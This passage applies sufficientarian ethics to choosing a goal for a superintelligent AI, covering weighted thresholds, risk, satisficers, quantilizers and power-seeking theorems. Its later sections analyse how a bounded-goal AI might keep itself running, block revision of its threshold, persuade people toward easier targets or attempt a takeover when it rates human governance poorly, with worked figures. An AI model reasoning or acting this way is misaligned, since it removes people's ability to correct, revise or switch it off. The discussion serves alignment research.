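In 2017 Hun Chung proposed another alternative, prospect utilitarianism, which he says keeps what is attractive about sufficientarianism without its faults. It adds up everyone's utility, but measures each person's utility using the threshold as a reference point. As in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychological account of choice, losses count for more than gains of the same size, and each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before. A gain or loss of a given size therefore matters most close to the threshold.

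Frankfurt's lifeboat illustrates this weighting. It holds ten people and forty units of food, and each person needs five units to reach the threshold. Suppose a person d units above the threshold has utility √d, and a person d units below it has utility −4√d. Equal shares leave everyone one unit short, for a total of −40. Feeding eight people fully leaves the other two five units short, for a total of about −17.9, so the AI saves the eight.

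Chung claims that his view always maximises the number of people who have enough. The shape of the curve guarantees this only if losses count heavily enough. With a 2 in place of the 4, saving eight people scores about −8.9. Saving seven and giving them 5.7 units each scores higher, at −7.5, so the AI would let an eighth person die to give the others a little extra food.

Cato and Chung (2025), in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, defend the view by appealing to continuity, the requirement that nearly identical distributions receive nearly the same moral evaluation. They argue that nobody can measure well-being exactly, so without continuity a small measurement error can reverse a moral judgement. Headcount views violate continuity. If the threshold is 10, they rank an outcome in which everyone is at 9.99 below one in which a single person is at 10 and everyone else is at 0.

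The philosopher Ben Davies replied to Chung that a sufficientarian could satisfy continuity if it covered everything that matters, such as autonomy as well as welfare. Cato and Chung prove that headcount views violate continuity however many goods they take into account. Nielsen thinks jumps in our evaluations are less troubling if the values behind them are satiable. Cato and Chung answer that a value can be satiable without any jump. For example, a person's autonomy might rise with her resources and level off once she has enough.

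They conclude that discontinuity is "simply a cost that sufficientarians must stomach". But one of their proofs shows that a goal of reducing shortfall is continuous if it adds no separate penalty for being below the threshold. The weighted objective is also continuous, because v changes slope at the threshold but doesn't jump. If w is 14, an error of 0.1 in one person's level changes the total by at most 1.4.

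The lifeboat is a harder problem for the weighted objective. If food is the metric, people are ten units short in total whether they all share equally or eight of them get enough, so the AI is indifferent between the two. Adding a fixed penalty for each person below the threshold would again save the eight, but Cato and Chung show that it also brings back the jump. They also object that sufficientarians would choose the size of the penalty just to get the right answer.

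Prospect utilitarianism gives the right answer without a jump, but it disadvantages the people furthest below the threshold. With the threshold at 10 and losses multiplied by 4, taking one unit from a person at 2 lowers the total value by about 0.7, and giving that unit to a person at 9 raises the total by 4. The AI therefore makes the transfer, much as an AI that minimised the headcount would. It is less extreme in Shields's example, where it gives the 98 units to the person at 1. In the four-person example it chooses C, which adds about 7.5, while B adds 5.7 and A adds 4.

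### What it costs to let someone fall

The weighted objective is attractive because it limits what people above the threshold can lose. With w at 14, the AI takes up to 14 units from them to give one unit to someone below. It refuses the move from (9, 10,000) to (11, 11), since the poorer person's gain counts for 15 and the richer person loses 9,989. It would approve the move only if w were more than 9,988.

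But w also limits how much protection people below the threshold have. If a person falls from 10 to 0, the AI counts her loss as 140. Suppose letting her fall would give a thousand well-off people 0.15 units each. Their gains add up to 150, so the AI must let her fall. If there were ten billion well-off people, each would need to gain only slightly more than 0.000000014 units.

In a well-known case of this kind from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a man is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, and rescuing him from severe pain would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Segall notes that absolute priority avoids this objection. The weighted objective is still open to it, because raising w only raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh the man's pain. A superintelligence might greatly increase both the number of people who could benefit and how much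 each could gain. It would presumably have to make such choices less often, but whenever it did, larger total benefits would weigh against helping the person below the threshold.

Nielsen objects that if other reasons can outweigh sufficiency, the view betrays the conviction that securing enough is paramount. Shields accepts that other reasons can outweigh it. He doesn't believe there is any disadvantage, however tiny, whose relief matters more than every other benefit. He adds that if only people who put sufficiency first may call themselves sufficientarians, the name will cover only implausible views. Likewise, if egalitarians had to care about equality above all else, they would all face the levelling-down objection. Shields is right about the name, but the person at 10 gets no assurance from his argument.

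The weighted objective gives no one a guarantee in the ordinary sense, which would hold however much others stood to gain from breaking it. It protects each person only while the possible gains to others stay below a certain level. People accept something similar from health services, which refuse some treatments because they cost too much. But patients can challenge those refusals, and a health service can't create billions of new beneficiaries.

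Casal's two-level view would restore a guarantee of sorts for people below 5. If they had absolute priority, the AI would choose B in the four-person example whatever C offered, because only B helps the person at 2. The AI could then impose unlimited losses on everyone else to help anyone below 5, though a very low threshold might make such cases rare.

A designer could also keep the weights and add a rule that the AI must never push anyone below the threshold. This would protect the person at 10, but what happens to the person at 2 would still depend on w, so the rule would most benefit people who already have enough.

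## What an AI would sacrifice to make certain that everyone has enough

In the cases so far, the AI knew the exact outcome of each option, but this is rarely true of real decisions. A new medicine may harm someone and a dam may fail, so even a superintelligence would have to act on probabilities. A sufficientarian goal for an AI must therefore rank gambles as well as outcomes, which changes what absolute priority demands.

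### Expected levels and final levels

A designer can apply the threshold before or after the uncertainty resolves. In ex ante evaluation, the AI compares each person's expected level with the threshold. The expected level is the average of the levels she might end up at, weighted by their probabilities. In ex post evaluation, the AI calculates the shortfall in each possible outcome and then averages the shortfalls.

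For example, suppose a treatment will leave a patient at a level of either 4 or 30, with equal chances, and the threshold for having enough is 10. Her expected level is 17, so ex ante she has enough. Ex post, she has an even chance of being six units short, so her expected shortfall is 3.

Ex ante evaluation fits the way people take risks on their own behalf, but it can make an AI act against its own goal. Suppose the threshold is 10, and the AI can either leave two people at 9 each or toss a coin that puts the winner at 20 and the loser at 0. The coin toss gives each person an expected level of 10, so nobody falls short ex ante and the AI chooses it. But the AI knows that either result will leave one person ten units short, which is worse by its own measure than the total shortfall of two units without the toss.

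A person's expected level can also be high enough when disaster is very likely. If she has a 1 per cent chance of ending at 1,000 and a 99 per cent chance of ending at 0, her expected level is 10, so she has enough ex ante. If the good outcome were a million instead, she would have enough even with a 99.999 per cent chance of ending at 0. The better the AI can make the good outcome, the larger the chance of ruin it is permitted to impose.

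Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025) develop the ex post alternative in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*. They observe that if only expected levels count, it doesn't matter how far someone might fall, provided the chance is small enough. On their view, a chance that someone will end up below the threshold is always a serious problem. They rank policies by lowest expected shortfall, then break ties by highest expected benefit above the threshold. This is the two-step goal of absolute priority, with expected amounts in place of certain ones.

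### A one-in-a-billion chance

This example, which is not from the paper, shows what such a goal would require of an AI. There are 1,000 people, the threshold is 10, and a person's shortfall is how far they are below the threshold.

- **Policy X** puts everyone at 1,000, except for a one-in-a-billion chance that one person falls to 9.
- **Policy Y** puts everyone at exactly 10 for certain.

| Goal | Choice ex post | Choice ex ante |
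|---|---|---|
| Minimise the headcount | Y | No preference |
| Absolute priority | Y | X |
| Upper-limit sufficientarianism | Y | No preference |
| Weighted objective | X, unless w is near 10¹⁵ | X |

The expected shortfall, judged ex post, is a billionth of a unit under X and zero under Y, so absolute priority requires Y even though 1,000 people lose 990 units each. Even the person at risk gains almost nothing from the protection, because the accident would have put her at 9 and the AI puts her at 10 to prevent it.

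An AI with the weighted objective compares the 990,000 more units that X provides above the threshold with the danger of X, which counts for about w divided by a billion. The AI therefore chooses X unless w is more than about 990 trillion.

Ex ante, everyone under X has an expected level of almost exactly 1,000. Nobody's expected level falls short under either policy, so an AI that follows absolute priority moves to the second step and selects X. That choice is sensible, but the AI reaches it by the same reasoning that let it expose someone to a 99 per cent chance of ruin.

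Crisp's exemption for trivial benefits does not help much here. If the accident left its victim at 0 instead of 9, her shortfall would not be trivial, and absolute priority judged ex post would still require choosing Y.

### Why absolute priority has no expected score

Adler and colleagues show that their ranking follows from a set of axioms. They assume a fixed population and a fixed list of possible states of the world, each with a known probability. In plain words, the axioms are:

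- **Pareto without risk.** When outcomes are certain, a change that benefits someone and harms nobody is an improvement.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which person faces which prospect.
- **Independence.** This is Chambers and Ye's separability, applied to gambles: we can ignore anyone whose level in every state would be the same under both policies. New evidence that Cleopatra had a miserable life, for instance, should not affect policy today.
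- **Absolute priority.** First treat every level above the threshold as if it were at the threshold, and compare the policies. Amounts above the threshold count only if this comparison is a tie.
- **Expected value on each side.** One can give every outcome a numerical score so that the policy with the higher expected score is better, as long as nobody could end up above the threshold. The same holds when nobody could end up below it.
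- **Continuity on each side.** When everyone stays on the same side of the threshold, tiny changes in people's levels do not cause abrupt changes in the ranking.

Only the two-step rankings satisfy all six, and they differ only in how they measure distance from the threshold.

The condition on expected value is restricted because no ranking can satisfy an unrestricted version together with absolute priority and Pareto without risk. The unrestricted version would require a single score for all outcomes, so that the best policy is always the one with the highest expected score. Economists often evaluate public policy this way, and it is a natural way to specify an AI's goal.

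The proof compares outcomes that are certain. The threshold is still 10, one person is anywhere from 9 to 10, and the others are either all at 11 or all at 12. If she is at 9.5, Pareto requires the outcome with the others at 12 to score higher than the one with them at 11, so there is a gap between the two scores. There is another gap if she is at 9.6, and by absolute priority both of its ends lie above both ends of the first. Every level from 9 to 10 therefore needs its own gap on the number line, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more levels than fractions, because the levels are uncountable and the fractions are countable, so the scores cannot exist.

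Computers store numbers to a limited number of decimal places, so the proof fails for them, and a large enough w would reproduce absolute priority for a fixed list of levels and probabilities. But the conflict returns as soon as the AI faces a smaller probability. With w at 10¹⁵, it chooses Y when the chance of the accident is one in a billion and X when the chance is one in ten billion. Absolute priority requires the AI to choose Y at any probability above zero, which no finite score can ensure.

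A designer who wants a single score must therefore give up either absolute priority or Pareto. Upper-limit sufficientarianism gives up Pareto above the threshold. Adler and colleagues prove that if Pareto applies only when nobody is above the threshold, minimising the expected shortfall and ignoring everything else is the only kind of goal that has a single score and satisfies absolute priority, full continuity and the remaining axioms. An AI that minimised the expected headcount would also have a single score, but that score would not improve when someone rose from 2 to 9.

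Keeping Pareto may give the two-step goal little advantage in practice. The AI reaches the second step only when two policies have exactly the same expected shortfall, and an AI that estimates risks finely will almost always find some difference. It would then rarely consider benefits above the threshold, and would behave much like an upper-limit AI. The upper-limit AI, which would already give up people's surplus for a small reserve, becomes more dangerous under risk. Some shortfall is nearly always possible, so it nearly always has a reason to take the surplus and to gather resources or power as insurance.

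### Risks that everyone shares

The AI may even overrule a unanimous choice. If the possible accident in X would instead put all 1,000 people at 9, everyone would face the same risk, and everyone's expected level would still be far above 10. If people want the highest expected level, they would all choose this gamble over Y, but absolute priority would still require the AI to choose Y.

Adler and colleagues prove that no ranking with absolute priority can avoid this, because such priority is incompatible with the principle that, when everyone shares the same risk, a policy that raises everyone's expected level is better. They point out that prioritarians who judge ex post also violate the principle. A prioritarian who values each level by its square root, for example, prefers everyone at 30 for certain to an even chance of everyone at 0 or everyone at 100, although the gamble has an expected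 level of 50. But she would accept the altered X because the danger is so small, whereas absolute priority rejects it however small the danger is.

Under the ex post goal, it also makes no difference whether people's misfortunes coincide. In an example from the paper, Ann and Bob each have an even chance of ending at 2 or 0. In one case, they either both get 2 or both get 0. In the other, exactly one of them gets 2. The two cases are equally good on the ex post ranking, which the paper defends on the ground that each person's own prospects are the same in both.

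An AI that minimises expected shortfall would treat a one-in-a-million chance that all eight billion people fall ten units short as equal to the certainty that 8,000 people do. Many people would think the first much worse, because nobody would be able to help the others recover. Someone who values solidarity might instead prefer the first, because everyone would share the same fate. A designer who cared about recovery or solidarity would have to add it to the AI's goal.

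### Widerquist's social maximum

The accident in X will almost certainly never happen. Widerquist reaches a similar conclusion from accidents that happen all the time. He distinguishes people who lack enough because of low income from people who lack enough because of illness, disability, accidents or crime, however much money they have. He then makes three empirical assumptions, for which he offers no evidence but which he thinks uncontroversial:

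1. Society can give every healthy person enough income.
2. It cannot fully protect everyone's health and safety, even if it spends everything it has.
3. Spending more on health and safety will always bring some more people up to the threshold, or closer to it.

Sufficiency is a demanding duty because death and serious injury, not only low income, can put people below the threshold. For example, if the state lowers the speed limit by one mile per hour, most drivers lose a little time and a few people escape death or serious injury. If the slower traffic pushes anyone below the threshold, the state can make up the loss with money, which it can't do for someone who dies in a crash. If sufficiency has absolute priority, the state must keep lowering the limit until the roads are perfectly safe, there are no cars left, or slower traffic harms the economy so much that it pushes more people below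 the threshold than it saves.

The same reasoning applies to Crisp's chocolates. Lorries that carry cocoa sometimes hit people, so a society that must never prefer chocolate to the relief of serious pain has to close the chocolate industry. Widerquist thinks examples like Crisp's mislead because they present a single choice. Each loss to the well-off is trivial, but a society that ignores trivial losses every time will eventually take everything they have above the threshold.

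Even a superintelligence could hardly reduce every risk to zero, as the ex post goal requires. Widerquist's society impoverishes itself for victims who are sure to exist, whereas the AI chooses Y for the sake of a victim who will probably never exist.

The threshold of 10 may not be a strict maximum, because an AI that minimised expected shortfall might leave people a margin above it. Any bad luck would put someone at exactly 10 below the threshold, whereas someone at 20 could lose several units and still have enough. But the AI would leave this margin only for people's safety, and would take it away if it could protect them with fewer resources by holding the reserves itself.

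Widerquist argues against what he calls the negative thesis, which in his usage includes the claim that no number of trivial benefits to the well-off can outweigh a significant benefit to someone badly off. His real target is therefore absolute priority. Knight finds a commitment to absolute priority in most of the sufficiency theorists he surveys, including Crisp, Huseby, Martha Nussbaum and Elizabeth Anderson, so Widerquist's argument applies to many versions of sufficientarianism.

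Widerquist argues that sufficientarians would be arbitrary to apply their principle to income alone, since illness, like poverty, leaves people with too little welfare. He adds that anyone who thinks consumption above the threshold doesn't matter for justice should be willing to give it all up. That doesn't follow, because someone can think that nobody has a claim of justice to a second helping of chocolate and still regret a world where nobody gets one.

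Judging people's levels ex ante answers part of his argument. Before a journey, nearly every driver's expected level is well above the threshold, so absolute priority gives no reason to lower the speed limit. But a person who already has a rare disease is below the threshold however she is judged, and her claim remains unlimited. The AI might therefore decline to use one unit of resources to prevent an injury and then use a million to treat it, unless it counted the resources needed for future treatment when deciding on prevention.

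### Ignoring tiny risks

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) explains why it is harder than it sounds to answer X and Y by saying that nobody should worry about a chance of one in a billion. Anyone who gives one consideration absolute priority over another has to say how likely it must be that the first is at stake before the priority applies. If any chance is enough, the priority determines almost every decision, and if only certainty is enough, it almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is a cut-off somewhere in between.

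In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith shows how a cut-off could work, using the example of a drive to fetch painkillers for a friend. If lives have absolute priority over headaches, and every chance of a fatal accident counts, the drive is wrong. Smith would let the driver delete any outcome less probable than a set cut-off, adjust the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and then apply absolute priority. He thinks even an ideal reasoner could have reason to do this, because someone who treats every errand as a matter of life and death can never give weight to a friend's headache. With the cut-off at one in a hundred million, an AI would delete the accident from X and choose X.

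Small risks add up, which creates a problem for a probability cut-off. Huemer imagines two acts that each have a probability just below the cut-off of doing something forbidden. Each act is permissible whether or not one performs the other, but doing both takes the total risk over the cut-off, so the pair is forbidden. With a cut-off of 1 per cent, two independent risks of 0.9 per cent add up to about 1.8 per cent. Courts face the same problem. If it is absolutely wrong to punish an innocent person, a judge might ignore a tiny doubt in each trial, but a system that holds enough trials will almost certainly punish someone innocent.

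Smith raises a related problem with a pile of ten million pills, one of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. If the cut-off is one in five million, handing a friend a pill from the pile is permissible. An AI that treated each pill as a separate decision could hand out the whole pile, and someone would certainly die. Smith's solution is to judge whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the bad outcome would be, not by how improbable. Drawing the poisoned pill is presumably no more abnormal than drawing any other, so the AI could not ignore that risk.

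A probability cut-off is especially unsafe in a superintelligence, which might make a trillion decisions a year. If each decision carried an independent one-in-a-billion chance of pushing someone below the threshold, about a thousand people would fall below it every year, and the AI would have ignored every one of those risks. It could also divide a plan with a 1 per cent chance of disaster into ten million steps, each with a chance of about one in a billion. If the designer instead applied the cut-off to all the AI's actions together, the total risk would nearly always exceed it, so the AI could ignore nothing and would end up with Y again.

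### Capping the sacrifice

The AI could count small risks rather than ignore them, but limit what it gives up to avoid them. The weighted objective does this by giving each unit of shortfall w times the weight of a unit above the threshold. If w is a million, the AI will give up at most a thousandth of a unit above the threshold to remove a one-in-a-billion chance that someone falls one unit short. Small risks also add up correctly, because the AI will give up at most one unit to remove a thousand such chances, whether it decides on them together or separately.

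Widerquist reaches a similar conclusion. He says that to avoid a social maximum, we have to give at least minimal weight to small benefits above the threshold and accept that chocolates will sometimes outweigh pain relief. Suppose w is 1,000, and a higher speed limit saves 100 million drivers a thousandth of a unit each but leaves one person ten units short. The gain is 100,000 and the loss counts for 10,000, so the AI raises the limit. Most people accept such policies as long as nobody knows who the victim will be, as with the airport terminal, but the AI would make the same choice even if the victim were known.

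Timmer tries to keep some absolute priority. He proposes at least two thresholds, the lowest perhaps at basic needs and the highest at more than enough for a very good life. Benefits below the lowest threshold have absolute priority only over benefits above the highest one. Against other benefits, they only get extra weight.

With thresholds at 10 and 100, an AI following this view would choose X over Y, because the 90 units X gives each person between the thresholds can outweigh a tiny risk. But if it could also put everyone at exactly 100 for certain, it would reject X, because X would add only benefits above the highest threshold and a chance that someone falls to 9. Widerquist warned that anyone who adds a higher threshold must be prepared for it to become the social maximum. A maximum of 100 is much better than one of 10, but the AI still gives up 900 units per person to avoid a one-in-a-billion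 risk.

Timmer's rules can also produce a circular ranking. Benefits above the highest threshold may outweigh benefits in the middle range, and those may outweigh benefits below the lowest threshold, but benefits below the lowest threshold always outweigh benefits above the highest. An AI that had to choose among all three might prefer another option to each one.

A fixed cap would be cruder than a weight because it wouldn't adjust to how much good the sacrifice does. Such a cap might let the AI use at most a tenth of everything people have above the threshold to protect those at risk of falling below it. This rules out Y. But in a safe year the AI would use the whole tenth on ever smaller risks, and in a pandemic it would stop at a tenth even if slightly more would save millions of people.

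### Counting security as part of having enough

The threshold could include a reasonable level of security. A person would have enough if her chance of ending up below 10 were no more than, say, one in a million over her lifetime. Under X, nobody's chance is higher than one in a billion, so everyone has enough and the AI chooses X. Someone with a 99 per cent chance of ruin does not have enough, whatever her expected level. This definition therefore avoids the worst results of both ex ante and ex post evaluation.

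It also handles accumulating risks better than Smith's cut-off does, because it limits the total risk the AI imposes on a person, not the risk from each decision. If the AI exposes someone to a thousand small dangers, it has to count them all. Huemer's two acts no longer create a paradox, since whether the second is permissible depends on whether the AI has already performed the first.

The designer would need stricter limits on the risk of worse outcomes, because a one-in-a-million chance of ending at 9 is much less serious than the same chance of years of torture. The designer would also have to decide what to do about risks people choose. An AI that minimised expected shortfall would have reason to stop people from climbing mountains. A security standard could instead require that people have the opportunity to be safe, much as Axelsen and Nielsen ask whether people have the opportunity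 to succeed.

Among eight billion people, a risk of one in a million each still means about 8,000 victims. They count as having enough until the harm happens, but not afterwards, and if the AI still gives them absolute priority, Widerquist's argument applies again to whichever of them are hardest to help. It also applies to a person whose genes leave her with a risk of two in a million that no treatment can quite reduce to one in a million, because the AI would have to take everyone else's surplus to keep trying. A security standard therefore works only if the AI gives finite weight to helping people who remain below it, which limits what it may take from others for them.

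## Whether a goal that can be met in full restrains a superintelligence

Another attraction of a standard of security is that an AI could meet it. Total welfare can always be higher, so a utilitarian AI could always use another planet to raise it. An AI that only has to ensure that everyone has enough might need just a small part of one planet. The hope is that it would then stop and leave people to decide what to do with everything else.

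Whether a superintelligence would stop once it met its goal depends on how it chooses between options, as well as on the goal itself. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. The capped AI described earlier, which maximises the sum of min(uᵢ, θ), still looks for the best option, even though its goal levels off at θ. The two are easy to confuse because neither has any use for welfare above the threshold, but they behave differently when outcomes are uncertain.

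Suppose an AI has three plans. If a plan fails, the shortfall is the same in each case.

| Plan | Chance that everyone has enough | Share of the world's resources the AI controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fund clinics, housing and food reserves | 96% | 2% |
| Also monitor every household for signs of need | 99.9% | 10% |
| Also take over industry and government | 99.9999% | 100% |

The capped AI chooses the third plan because its expected score keeps rising with the probability that people reach θ, even though the score itself stops rising once they do. A satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success could choose the first plan or the third, since all three qualify and its rule doesn't favour the mildest. If its designer raised the target to 99.99 per cent as a precaution, only the third plan would qualify.

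### Limited goals and unlimited means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives a general reason to doubt that modest goals lead to modest behaviour. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims, such as self-preservation, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. An AI whose goal is that everyone has enough next year has a reason to still be running next year, so that it can help.

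An AI with a fixed threshold in its goal also has a reason to keep that goal. If people raised the threshold θ from 10 to 12, the AI would then sometimes risk someone's security at 10 to bring others up to 12, which is a loss by its present goal. Timmer's defence of thresholds requires that people can revise them, and the AI has a reason to prevent such revisions.

Bostrom allows for exceptions to the tendency of agents to preserve their final goals, such as an agent with a final goal about its own goals. A designer could use such an exception by defining the threshold θ as whatever level people set through a fair procedure. The AI would no longer have a reason to block a revision, but it would have a reason to persuade people to set a low threshold, which is easier to meet.

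Bostrom argues informally for the instrumental convergence thesis, and claims only that aims such as gaining power are likely for a wide range of goals and situations. An AI whose goal is almost fully met has only weak reasons to gain more power, but a weak reason is enough if the AI has no other goal that counts against it.

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* gives an example of how this might happen. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the book, explains that an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips never has a reason to stop. Once it has apparently made them, it always gains more from becoming surer that there are ten than from doing nothing, so it may turn ever more resources into equipment for checking. A sufficientarian AI would have far more to check, since the levels of eight billion people change every day and are harder to measure than a number of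 paperclips.

The comparison is unfair to the sufficientarian AI in one respect. Its goal concerns people, unlike the paperclip agent's, and turning cities into computers would push their inhabitants below the threshold. The goal therefore rules out the crudest forms of takeover. But it doesn't protect what people have above the threshold, which the AI might already give up for a little more certainty, and it doesn't protect other planets. It also doesn't protect people's ability to switch the AI off, unless that ability is part of having enough.

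A deadline would remove much of the reason to keep checking. If the order is for ten paperclips by six o'clock, nothing the agent does at seven can affect whether it succeeded. But a single deadline suits welfare goals badly. An AI whose goal was for everyone to have enough on 1 January 2040 would feed people the seed for next year's crop on 31 December, and would have no reason to help them on 2 January. A goal that repeats each year avoids this. It also gives the AI a reason not to seize a continent to recheck this year's figures, because doing so might start a war that leaves people without enough next year. That protects people only while the seizure is more dangerous to the goal than the error it would correct, and a superintelligence might be able to seize a continent with very little risk to its goal.

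Penalizing the AI for the resources it controls works better. Suppose its score is the chance of success in percentage points, minus 0.2 for each per cent of the world's resources it controls. The three plans then score 95.6, 97.9 and about 80, so the AI chooses the second. If the penalty is 1 point per per cent instead of 0.2, it chooses the first.

The threshold helps here because an AI with a 99.9 per cent chance of meeting it can add at most a tenth of a percentage point, so even a small penalty for taking control is certain to outweigh the gain from taking everything. A utilitarian AI's possible gains have no such limit, and a large enough prospect would outweigh any fixed penalty. But the penalty has to cover every kind of control that matters. If it covered only what the AI held directly, the AI could persuade officials to hold things for it.

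### Armstrong's argument about satisficers

If the trouble comes from maximising, a designer might prefer a true satisficer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that this would be about as dangerous. On his definition, a satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a target. If U is the number of paperclips and the target is nine, it is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. Armstrong then compares two situations, writing E for the expected value:

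E(U, if an agent that maximises U exists) ≥ E(U, if an agent that satisfices U exists)

This holds, except in special cases, because a maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So if a satisficer can rewrite its own program, turning itself into a maximiser is an easy way to reach its target.

The inequality shows that a satisficer may find becoming a maximiser acceptable, not that it has a reason to become one, so it doesn't fully support the post's title. Several commenters on the post made this objection, and Armstrong agreed that a satisficer would be content to stay as it was if that met its target. The argument is stronger when the satisficer's ordinary conduct would not meet the target.

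One commenter supplied a case of this kind. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is about to enter a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so her expected prize is 8.5, below her target. She can meet the target only by making herself a maximiser before the game. She would then refuse the nine, which would raise her expected prize to 9. An agent that could commit to a whole strategy in advance wouldn't need to rewrite itself, but it would play the game as a maximiser does.

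Sally's case depends on whether the cap applies to the average or to each outcome. Her target applies to her average prize, so ten paperclips in one outcome make up for eight in the other. If she counted no more than nine paperclips in any outcome, she would score 8.5 with either strategy, so she would have no reason to change. Another commenter makes the same distinction with a gamble that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The average is ten, which satisfies an agent that caps the average at nine, while an agent that caps each outcome sees almost no value in the gamble. For a sufficientarian AI, this is the difference between ex ante and ex post evaluation. Judging ex post removes Sally's reason to change, but an AI that maximises a capped score is already a maximiser and has the paperclip agent's reasons to keep checking.

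Requiring that the expected utility never fall below the target again does not help either. Armstrong points out that the AI could satisfy this by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the target, since no later information could then lower its estimate. An AI that always had to expect everyone to have enough would therefore do best to avoid checking whether they did.

A more hopeful suggestion in the same discussion is to give the AI many targets, since the more things it has to secure, the harder it is to find a plan that secures them all while ruining whatever its designers forgot. Armstrong replies that many targets are formally the same as one, because the AI can track whichever is furthest from being met. That is true, but adding targets can still rule out some harmful plans. Locking everyone up and feeding them well would meet a nutrition target but not the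 targets on Axelsen and Nielsen's list of central areas of life, which includes political freedom and respectful relations with others. Their version of sufficiency is therefore probably a safer target than a single measure of welfare, though only against dangers that the list covers.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different limit, on how hard an agent searches. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with an agent that must make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Maximising is dangerous here because the utility function leaves out something people care about. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each plan in a set, such as the plans human officials would draw up. It ranks the plans by utility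 and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

If q is 1 per cent, the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as the officials to choose any given plan. If they would choose a disastrous plan once in a million times, the quantilizer would choose it at most once in ten thousand. The same factor limits the expected amount of any harm, including harms that nobody thought to measure. But this guarantee covers only a single choice and assumes that the base distribution is fairly safe. Over three choices in a row, a harmful sequence could become a million times as likely.

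Quantilizers work well with threshold goals. Suppose 3 per cent of the officials' plans would give at least a 95 per cent chance that everyone has enough, and the AI scores each plan only as a pass or a fail. The top 1 per cent of plans would then all pass, but they would be tied with the other passing plans. If the AI picks among all the passing plans in proportion to their base probabilities, it behaves like an official who happened to find a plan that works, and no plan becomes more than about 33 times as likely as before. If it instead ranked plans by their exact chance of success, it would favour the more extreme ones.

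The drawback is that the AI can do little that officials wouldn't. If none of their plans would bring everyone to the threshold, the quantilizer has no adequate plan to choose. The main reason to want a superintelligence is that it might find plans no official would think of, but these have almost no probability in the base distribution.

### Counting the goals that favour power

Alex Turner and co-authors gave a mathematical form to part of Bostrom's thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Turner later extended the result to satisficers, quantilizers and many other decision rules. For example, suppose an AI can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of nine others. Each way of assigning a fixed set of ten different values to these outcomes is a possible goal. Being switched off is the best outcome under only a tenth of these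 goals, so a maximiser stays on under the other nine tenths. A satisficer that picks at random among acceptable outcomes also stays on nine times in ten, averaged over the same goals.

In this sense, most goals favour keeping options open, even under a relaxed decision rule. The theorems assume an environment in which staying on leads to more outcomes than being switched off, and they count every shuffled version of a goal equally. They can't be used to predict which goal a designer or a training process will produce, and a sufficientarian goal is not picked at random. If people could keep everyone above θ without the AI, the outcome in which it is off would meet that goal.

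Even then, an AI that picked at random among ten acceptable outcomes would stay on nine times in ten. That result comes from the random choice, which a designer can replace. More recent work proposes this for aspiration-based agents, which try to bring some expected quantity to a target level instead of raising it as far as possible. Its defenders accept that choosing at random among acceptable plans is unsafe, and want designers to use explicit safety criteria instead. In the table of three plans, an AI that took the acceptable plan with the least control for itself would choose the first. A maximiser can seldom use such a rule, because it seldom faces an exact tie. A satisficer's threshold leaves many plans acceptable, so the rule can largely determine which one it chooses.

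### Caution can favour taking control

All this assumes an AI that could take control if it chose to. If the attempt might fail, a bounded goal looks more useful, because an agent that needs little has less to gain from a gamble. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes training AIs so that each further dollar, or unit of computing power, is worth less to them than the last. Its preferred utility function is

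u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how quickly the curve flattens. The curve approaches 1 and never reaches it. Suppose α is 0.01, and a misaligned AI thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of seizing the universe and a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. It would cooperate for about $394. If its utility rose in a straight line with resources, it would demand more than half the universe.

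A sharp threshold has much the same effect. If the AI's utility rose in a straight line to $1,000 and then stayed flat, it would cooperate for $981.

But a payment doesn't satisfy the sufficientarian AI, because its goal concerns other people's levels rather than its own wealth. It would compare the chance that everyone has enough if people stay in charge with the chance if it attempts a takeover. Suppose it estimates an 80 per cent chance if people stay in charge. It also expects a takeover to have a 90 per cent chance of success, and it puts the chance that everyone then has enough at 99.9 per cent if the takeover succeeds and 50 per cent if it fails. Attempting a takeover therefore gives about a 95 per cent chance overall, and an AI that maximised this chance would make the attempt. It would cooperate if people could raise the chance under their own control to 97 per cent. The bounded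 goal thus makes the AI cautious, but that caution may lead it to prefer being in charge if it has a low opinion of human governments.

Forethought also warns against making AIs too risk-averse. An AI with a much higher α would steal $10 with 99 per cent certainty rather than accept a 51 per cent chance of $394. A very low threshold θ would have the same effect, because once a small amount is enough, the AI can only improve its chance of getting that amount. Lowering θ to make the AI easier to satisfy could therefore make it more willing to break rules to improve that chance.

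Forethought acknowledges that the proposal doesn't cover AIs that are almost sure to win a rebellion. A superintelligence might well be such an AI. The proposal is meant for earlier systems, which could help make later ones safe. Its supporters think training could succeed because risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately. In a later discussion, Forethought contrasts the proposal with quantilizers and calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

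### How learning systems encode a threshold

Machine-learning researchers already have several ways to build a threshold into a system. In the table, A is the good that people must have enough of, B is whatever else the system pursues, and t is the required level of A.

| Code | Rule | Closest variant |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Maximise E(B), provided that E(A) ≥ t | Absolute priority up to t, judged ex ante |
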